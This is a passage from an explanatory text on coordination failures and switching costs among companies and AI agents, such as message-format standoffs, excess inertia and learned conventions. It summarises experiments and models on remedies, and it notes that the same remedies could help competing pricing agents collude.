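| Agents that move to L | If changing is free | If changing costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | They return to R | They return to R |
| 35 | They return to R | The mix is frozen |
| 45 | Everyone moves to L | The mix is frozen |
| 55 | Everyone moves to L | Everyone moves to L |

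Because of the switching cost, the R convention survives an update that affects 45 agents and would otherwise have ended it, but a smaller update can now leave a lasting split.

The retirement of a widely used model could end such a split, because changing format may cost a company almost nothing extra when it has to replace its model anyway. If most of the 100 companies had to replace their models in the same month, the mix would start to change. With 45 agents on L, L is worth 0.25 more than R, so these companies would choose L. With 35, R is worth 0.25 more, so they would choose R. Which format became the convention would therefore depend on the split left by an accidental update.

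## Who pays when somebody has to change

When a population of companies stays split between two message formats, many pairs of companies have systems that can't work together. Either company could fix this by switching to the other's format. Both would benefit, but only the one that switched would pay for new software and tests, so each would prefer that the other switch.

In the earlier disputes over formats, one company could recover the cost of changing formats sooner than the other, so it changed. Now suppose a match is worth the same to the manufacturer and the supplier, whichever format they use, and changing costs them the same. They stay mismatched if neither changes, or if both change in the same round, in which case both also pay for the change.

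### Two systems that do not match

Let a match be worth 1 a round to each company and a mismatch 0, and let c be the cost of a change. S is the discounted total from staying matched from now on. V is what a company can expect at the start of a round in which the systems still don't match. If the partner changes with probability p, a company's two options are worth:

changing: (1 − p) · S + p · δV − c

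staying: p · S + (1 − p) · δV

If both companies were certain to change, each would do better to stay. If both were certain to stay, each would do better to change, as long as c is below S. Two companies that reason in the same way therefore have to leave the decision to chance, and they are willing to do so only if both options are worth the same. Setting them equal gives

p = 1/2 − c / (2(S − δV))

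Putting this back into either line gives V = (S − c)/(2 − δ). If δ is 0.9 and a change costs 1, S is 10, V is about 8.18, and p is about 0.31. The systems match again when exactly one company changes, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). That is about 43 percent per round, compared with 50 percent if changing is free. Higher costs slow the repair much more:

| Cost of a change | Chance that each company changes | Chance of repair per round | Average rounds until repair | Value to each company | Value to a company that alone changes at once |
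|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 31% | 43% | 2.3 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 15% | 25% | 3.9 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1% | 2% | 51 | 0.9 | 1 |

In every row, a company would be better off paying for the change immediately than going through the standoff. But this works only if its partner doesn't also change in that round, and the company can't count on that. In other equilibria, one particular company always changes, but the situation gives the two companies no basis for choosing which one.

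### A test with 266 people

Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, solve this model and test it in an experiment. They also consider players who are unsure whether they are mismatched. With δ at 0.9 and a switching cost of 1, both players wait if they think there is at least a 31 percent chance that they already match. Below 31 percent, the surer they are of a mismatch, the more readily they change.

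The experimenters paired 266 participants from a student pool at Florida State University. Each participant had two coloured platforms and didn't know which colours matched the partner's. Pairs had a one-third chance of starting with a match. In every round, each participant chose a percentage chance of switching, from 0 to 100, and the computer used that chance to decide whether they switched. After each round, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing.

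In half of the treatments, outcomes were clear. A matched pair always earned 190 points each and a mismatched pair 120. In the others, outcomes were noisy, because a matched pair earned 260 points half of the time and 120 otherwise. A bad round therefore didn't prove that the platforms were mismatched. Within each half, switching cost 0, 10 or 30 points. The theory predicts these average chances of switching:

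| Cost in points | Participants (clear, noisy) | First round, clear | First round, noisy | Once a mismatch is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28, 28 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 48, 56 | 38.9% | 34.9% | 46.3% |
| 30 | 54, 52 | 20.4% | 11.9% | 40.1% |

The theory's predictions were most accurate when outcomes were clear and participants knew they were mismatched. In that case, their average chance of switching fell as the cost rose, though it was somewhat below the prediction at costs of 10 and 30. Most participants randomised, and fewer than a fifth always chose a zero chance of switching. In the first round with clear outcomes, participants also switched less when it cost more. The share who chose zero in the first round of all four games rose from 11 percent at no cost to 31 percent at 10 points and 57 percent at 30.

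The fit was weaker when outcomes were noisy. Raising the cost from 10 to 30 points made no significant difference in the first round. Participants also reacted too little to evidence about whether they matched and too much to runs of bad luck. After several failures in a row they switched more, even when an earlier success had already proved that their platforms matched. Ballard and Boosey suspect that many reacted to the failures without working out what each one implied. With practice, participants left a known match less often, and average payoffs rose by 13 to 16 percent between the first and fourth games in the noisy treatments with a cost.

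With clear outcomes, all but one of 259 pairs found a match. With noisy outcomes, about 7 percent of pairs never had a successful round. But even the highest cost in the experiment was less than half of what a match added in a single round, so the predicted chance of repair fell only from 50 to 48 percent. The experiment therefore supports the theory when changing costs little, but it doesn't test the long standoffs in the lower rows of the first table.

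Noise is likely to cause similar trouble between AI agents. An exchange can fail because of an outage or a badly worded request, even when the formats match. A company that can't tell such a failure from a format mismatch may pay for a format change that breaks a working connection.

### When everyone has to move

Two companies that share an inferior format face a different problem, because both have to change. If each knows that the other would also benefit from switching, either can go first and expect the other to follow.

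Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that two companies can fail to switch even when both want to, if each knows only its own gain. Each may wait to see whether the other switches. Economists call this *excess inertia*.

Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, turned Farrell and Saloner's model into an experiment. Each of two players privately learns a number v, drawn evenly from 0 to 10, which measures how much it likes the new platform. Its payoffs are:

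| | Other stays | Other moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | 7 | 5 |
| **Moves** | v | v + 2 |

Each player can move in the first stage, or wait and decide in the second after seeing what the other did. Nobody can undo a move. A player whose v is below 3 never moves, because even being left behind gives it 5, which is more than v + 2. A player whose v is above 5 would like both players to move.

A player should lead, however, only if its v is above 6. At exactly 6, leading and waiting both earn 7.4 on average. A player that leads earns 8 if the other follows (a 70 percent chance) and 6 otherwise. A player that waits earns 8 if the other leads (a 40 percent chance) and 7 otherwise. Two players whose v is 5.5 will therefore both wait and get 7 each, although they would each get 7.5 by moving together.

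With these payoffs, such a stalemate affects only about 1 percent of pairs. If a leader left alone on the new platform gets half of v instead of v, leading is worthwhile only if v is above 7.3, and the share of pairs in a stalemate rises to about 5 percent. So most of the loss in this model comes from the danger of being left alone on the new platform.

In 1,913 games, people followed readily but were reluctant to lead. Players who, in theory, should have waited and followed moved 87 to 90 percent of the time if the other player had moved, and stayed more than 90 percent of the time if the other had stayed. Players with a high v led 92 percent of the time when leading was best whatever the other did. Players with an equally high v led 71 percent of the time when a leader got only half of v if the other didn't follow, so that leading was best only if the other was likely enough to follow.

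### History and stray payoffs

A group can also stay in a bad pattern because of its members' earlier experience. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, had groups of four choose between high and low effort for 60 rounds. High effort paid off only if all four chose it, and the experimenter gradually changed the cost of effort. Switching between the two levels was free.

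When the cost parameter reached 0.5, all four members faced the same payoffs whatever had happened before. Everyone earned $3 if all chose high effort and 75 cents if all chose low effort, while a member who chose high effort when someone else didn't lost $1.50. Groups that had started with cheap effort achieved high effort 85 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for groups that had started with expensive effort. After the cost had fallen further and come back to 0.5, the groups that had started with expensive effort achieved high effort 69 percent of the time.

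A temporary subsidy might therefore move companies to a better pattern that they then keep. But the cost in Romero's experiment fell slightly below zero before it rose again, so an equivalent subsidy would have to be very generous. The groups also spent only three rounds at 0.5 on each pass, too few to show how long the improvement would have lasted.

Small features of the payoffs can matter as much as history. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) studied markets of four people, two of each of two types, such as buyers and sellers. In every fifteen rounds, they could use only one platform for the first five and could choose between two for the other ten. With one set of payoffs, more than 80 percent soon chose the better platform whenever they could.

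Heggedal and Helland then raised one payoff, the amount a person earned by being the only one of their type on the worse platform with both people of the other type. Nobody could expect that situation to last, and the better platform remained payoff dominant and risk dominant. Yet its share fell below 30 percent in the last ten rounds, probably because people repeated choices that had once paid well. Learning algorithms do the same, so an occasional large reward could also draw AI agents back to an inferior format. Starting with the worse platform made people less likely to move to the better one later.

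The cost of changing a price creates a similar problem for firms. When a firm's costs rise, it may prefer to raise its price only if its competitors raise theirs. Economist Writing Every Day's *Sticky Prices as Coordination Failure Working Paper* describes an experiment by Joy Buchanan and David Munro. Almost everyone changed prices when doing so was free, but almost nobody did when it carried a charge and costs had risen or fallen only slightly. In the range where everyone adjusting and nobody adjusting were both equilibria, groups often settled on neither. Between half and 80 percent of participants adjusted, and more did so after larger changes in costs.

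### Deciding in advance who adapts

When two systems are mismatched, the simplest remedy is for their companies to agree in advance which one will change. If changing costs 1, the named company gets 9 and its partner gets 10, compared with about 8.2 each in the standoff. The agreement doesn't need a penalty clause, because if the partner is sure to stay put, the named company does worse by waiting. Changing one round later is worth only 0.9 · 9 = 8.1. Deciding who changes by a coin toss that both can see works equally well, and gives each company 9.5 on average.

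Without an explicit rule for who should switch, people look for one in their history. In Ballard and Boosey's experiment, some participants switched away from a platform they knew to be a match. They were then more likely than their partners to switch again. With clear outcomes and a switching cost of 30, 83 percent of the partners never switched afterwards, leaving the person who had broken the match to restore it.

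But the same history can support the opposite rule, that someone who has already made one change shouldn't have to make the next. When outcomes were noisy, a large share of the partners never switched, while a smaller group always did. If the two people in a pair follow different rules, they can both switch or both wait. A contract can prevent this, for example by requiring whoever last updated its system to restore the connection. For AI agents, it should also cover updates by an outside model provider, which can break a connection when neither company has done anything.

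Requiring the company with the lower switching cost to adapt would save money, but it would also give each company a reason to exaggerate its cost or make its system harder to change.

### Paying the one who changes

Compensation spreads the burden more fairly but doesn't settle which company should change. Suppose that whenever only one company changes, its partner refunds the full cost. In the model above, each company then changes with probability one half, and the chance of repair returns to 50 percent. Each company's expected payoff is still only about 8.2. The systems match sooner, but the companies pay for more changes, including cases where both change and remain mismatched.

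An outside sponsor that paid for every change would do no better overall. With a cost of 1, it would spend about 1.8 on average and raise the two companies' combined value by the same amount. Compensation is more useful when only one company should move, as in the earlier mismatch, where a contribution of slightly more than 6 would persuade the manufacturer to change.

For cases where both players have to move, Heggedal and colleagues calculated the effects of two subsidies, a prize for leading a successful joint move and insurance for a leader whom nobody follows. The two had the same effect per unit spent, and each added less to the players' payoffs than it cost. Larger subsidies gave worse returns, and so did subsidies to players who made mistakes. The team didn't test these subsidies on people, and the calculation covers a single move. In a long relationship, a short subsidy could still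 be worthwhile if the new pattern lasted after the money stopped.

### Updating together and talking first

In the message-format game, a company that abandons the older format before its partner does earns 0 a day instead of 2 until the partner follows. If both companies revise their agents once a month but on different dates, the first to switch could lose up to 60. They can avoid this loss by agreeing to update on the same day. A date when both have to replace their models anyway would work especially well.

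When a pair needs only one change, updating at the same time is harmful because both may change, so taking turns is better. In the earlier example, if changing costs less than 1, the first company to get a chance will change at once, since that earns it more than 9. Waiting would earn it at most 0.9 · 10 = 9, if its partner changes in the next round.

A shared update date also has a drawback when companies need to change format together. When they move one after another, a follower can see that the leader has committed, and the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues suggests that most followers will switch too. With a shared date, each company has to trust that the other will use that date to change format.

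Talking beforehand can create this trust. In one session with 20 people, Heggedal and colleagues let players announce which platform they intended to choose, without binding them to it. Among pairs whose messages agreed, payoffs reached 95 percent of the maximum, against 89 percent for similar pairs who couldn't communicate. Players can believe such messages when both want the same move, because neither gains by misleading the other. The messages help less when the players prefer different platforms.

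Larger groups can also start small. Romero describes an earlier experiment by Roberto Weber in which groups that started with twelve people never coordinated on high effort, while groups that started small and grew slowly to twelve sometimes did. Companies could adopt a new format with a few trusted partners and add others once it works.

### A coordinator for changing roles

An agreement about who does what can become outdated. In *Position*, Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of AI agents should keep a central coordinator after training. The coordinator sees the state of the whole team and occasionally gives each agent a role or goal, while the agents choose their own actions in between.

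Their illustration has four agents and four lanes, each with room for one agent. If identical agents choose lanes at random, each collides with another 58 percent of the time. They have the same difficulty as two companies that don't know which should switch. Fixed roles prevent collisions as long as the right assignment stays the same, but here it changes every 25 steps, and no agent can see the change.

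A coordinator that sends new assignments at least every 25 steps catches every change. If it sends them less often, it misses some changes, and the agents continue in outdated roles. Agents recover without retraining as soon as the next message arrives, so the delay depends on how often the coordinator sends messages. If the coordinator fails, the agents keep their last roles. In one case this lowered the team's total reward from 670 to 432. Teams that had received less frequent messages lost a smaller share of their reward.

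Lee and colleagues calculated these results for a very simple game in which all agents want the same thing and the coordinator knows the right answer. Two separate companies would probably follow a coordinator that only tossed a coin for them, because each does best by following it if the other does. They would have more reason to dispute its decision if it had to choose between a format the manufacturer prefers and one the supplier prefers.

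### Removing a convention without a replacement

An owner may also want its agents to stop following a convention that has become unsafe or illegal. Suppose two web caches have learned to store only one copy of each file between them and fetch files from each other. If a new rule forbids the exchange, blocking the requests isn't enough, because each cache still relies on the other for the files it doesn't store.

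Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Must Change*, call this a coordination gap. They tested methods for removing a learned convention from teams of agents in five simulated environments. In the cooking, warehouse and food-gathering tasks, five of the methods removed the convention completely, but the teams then earned nothing. These methods included blocking forbidden actions during operation and retraining the agents with a penalty. Deleting examples of the convention from the training data preserved most of the teams' performance but rarely removed the convention.

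Wu and colleagues' own method also trains the agents on alternative ways to cooperate. It had these results:

| Task | Convention completed before | Convention completed after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooking** | 100% | 0% | 216 | 109 |
| **Warehouse** | 88% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| **Food gathering** | 79% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **Combat game** | 47% | 14% | 8.4 | 7.3 |
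| **Flocking robots** | 36% | 16% | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The cooking team lost half of its reward, probably because its work depended heavily on the old convention. In the combat game, the old convention still appeared in half of the trials under the conditions most likely to bring it back. So the method reduces the problem but doesn't always remove the old convention or produce an equally good replacement.

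It was also 102 to 585 times as fast as training the teams from scratch. Leaving a convention can therefore take much less time than building a new system, provided that the agents also have time to learn what to do instead. However, the method changes the whole team, and the manufacturer couldn't use it to retrain the supplier's agent. If the manufacturer changed only its own agent, it might create the gap that the method is meant to fill.

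### Steering before a pattern settles

Agents that are still learning change their policies anyway, so it may be easiest to influence which pattern they reach during that time. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents that gradually adjust how likely they are to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, whether such agents end up cooperating depends on how likely they are to cooperate at the start.

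Ordinary learning treats the other agent's policy as fixed. An added correction accounts for how an agent's present behaviour will affect what its partner learns next. Once the agents are heading towards cooperation, the correction can be phased out, and ordinary learning is enough to get them there. With 80 random starting points, 31.25 percent of pairs ended up cooperating without the correction, 41.25 percent with it on throughout, and 42.5 percent when it was later switched off.

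The confidence intervals for these percentages overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. A systematic grid of 441 starting points gives stronger evidence. The share that led to cooperation rose from 27 to 43 percent, and every starting point that had led to cooperation still did. Most of the improvement came from starting points near the boundary between the two outcomes. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose from 8 to 37 percent.

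Trials with neural networks were inconclusive. In a cooking game, the typical run earned nothing with or without the correction, and one exceptional run accounted for most of the apparent gain. None of these experiments penalized agents for changing policy. If each update carried a penalty, steering agents early would probably still incur a smaller total penalty than moving them after they had settled, but nobody appears to have measured the difference.

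### The same remedies among competitors

Each of these remedies helps the players reach an outcome they prefer, regardless of its effect on anyone else. For competing sellers, that outcome may be a high price. Shcherbinin and colleagues leave the choice of target to whoever uses their method. If the agents set prices and the target is the equilibrium that is best for those agents, the correction could steer them towards collusion.

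Competitors may be able to coordinate even without a message or a coordinator. Economist Writing Every Day quotes a speech in which Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, discussed firms that had been afraid to raise prices alone. She argued that when the pandemic raised costs for all of them, the shared shock acted as an implicit means of coordination. Buchanan and Munro's finding that more people adjust prices after larger shocks fits this explanation. A software update that reached all sellers on the same day could have a similar effect.

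A switching cost can also protect customers. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, charging sellers for each revision of their pricing rules could keep prices low. A provider that revised every seller's rule for free would remove that protection.

Companies can limit this danger by restricting what they coordinate. The manufacturer and the supplier need to agree on a message format and a date for adopting it, but competing sellers that adopt the same format don't need to tell each other their future prices or pricing rules. A shared coordinator for their agents could handle the technical change without access to that information.
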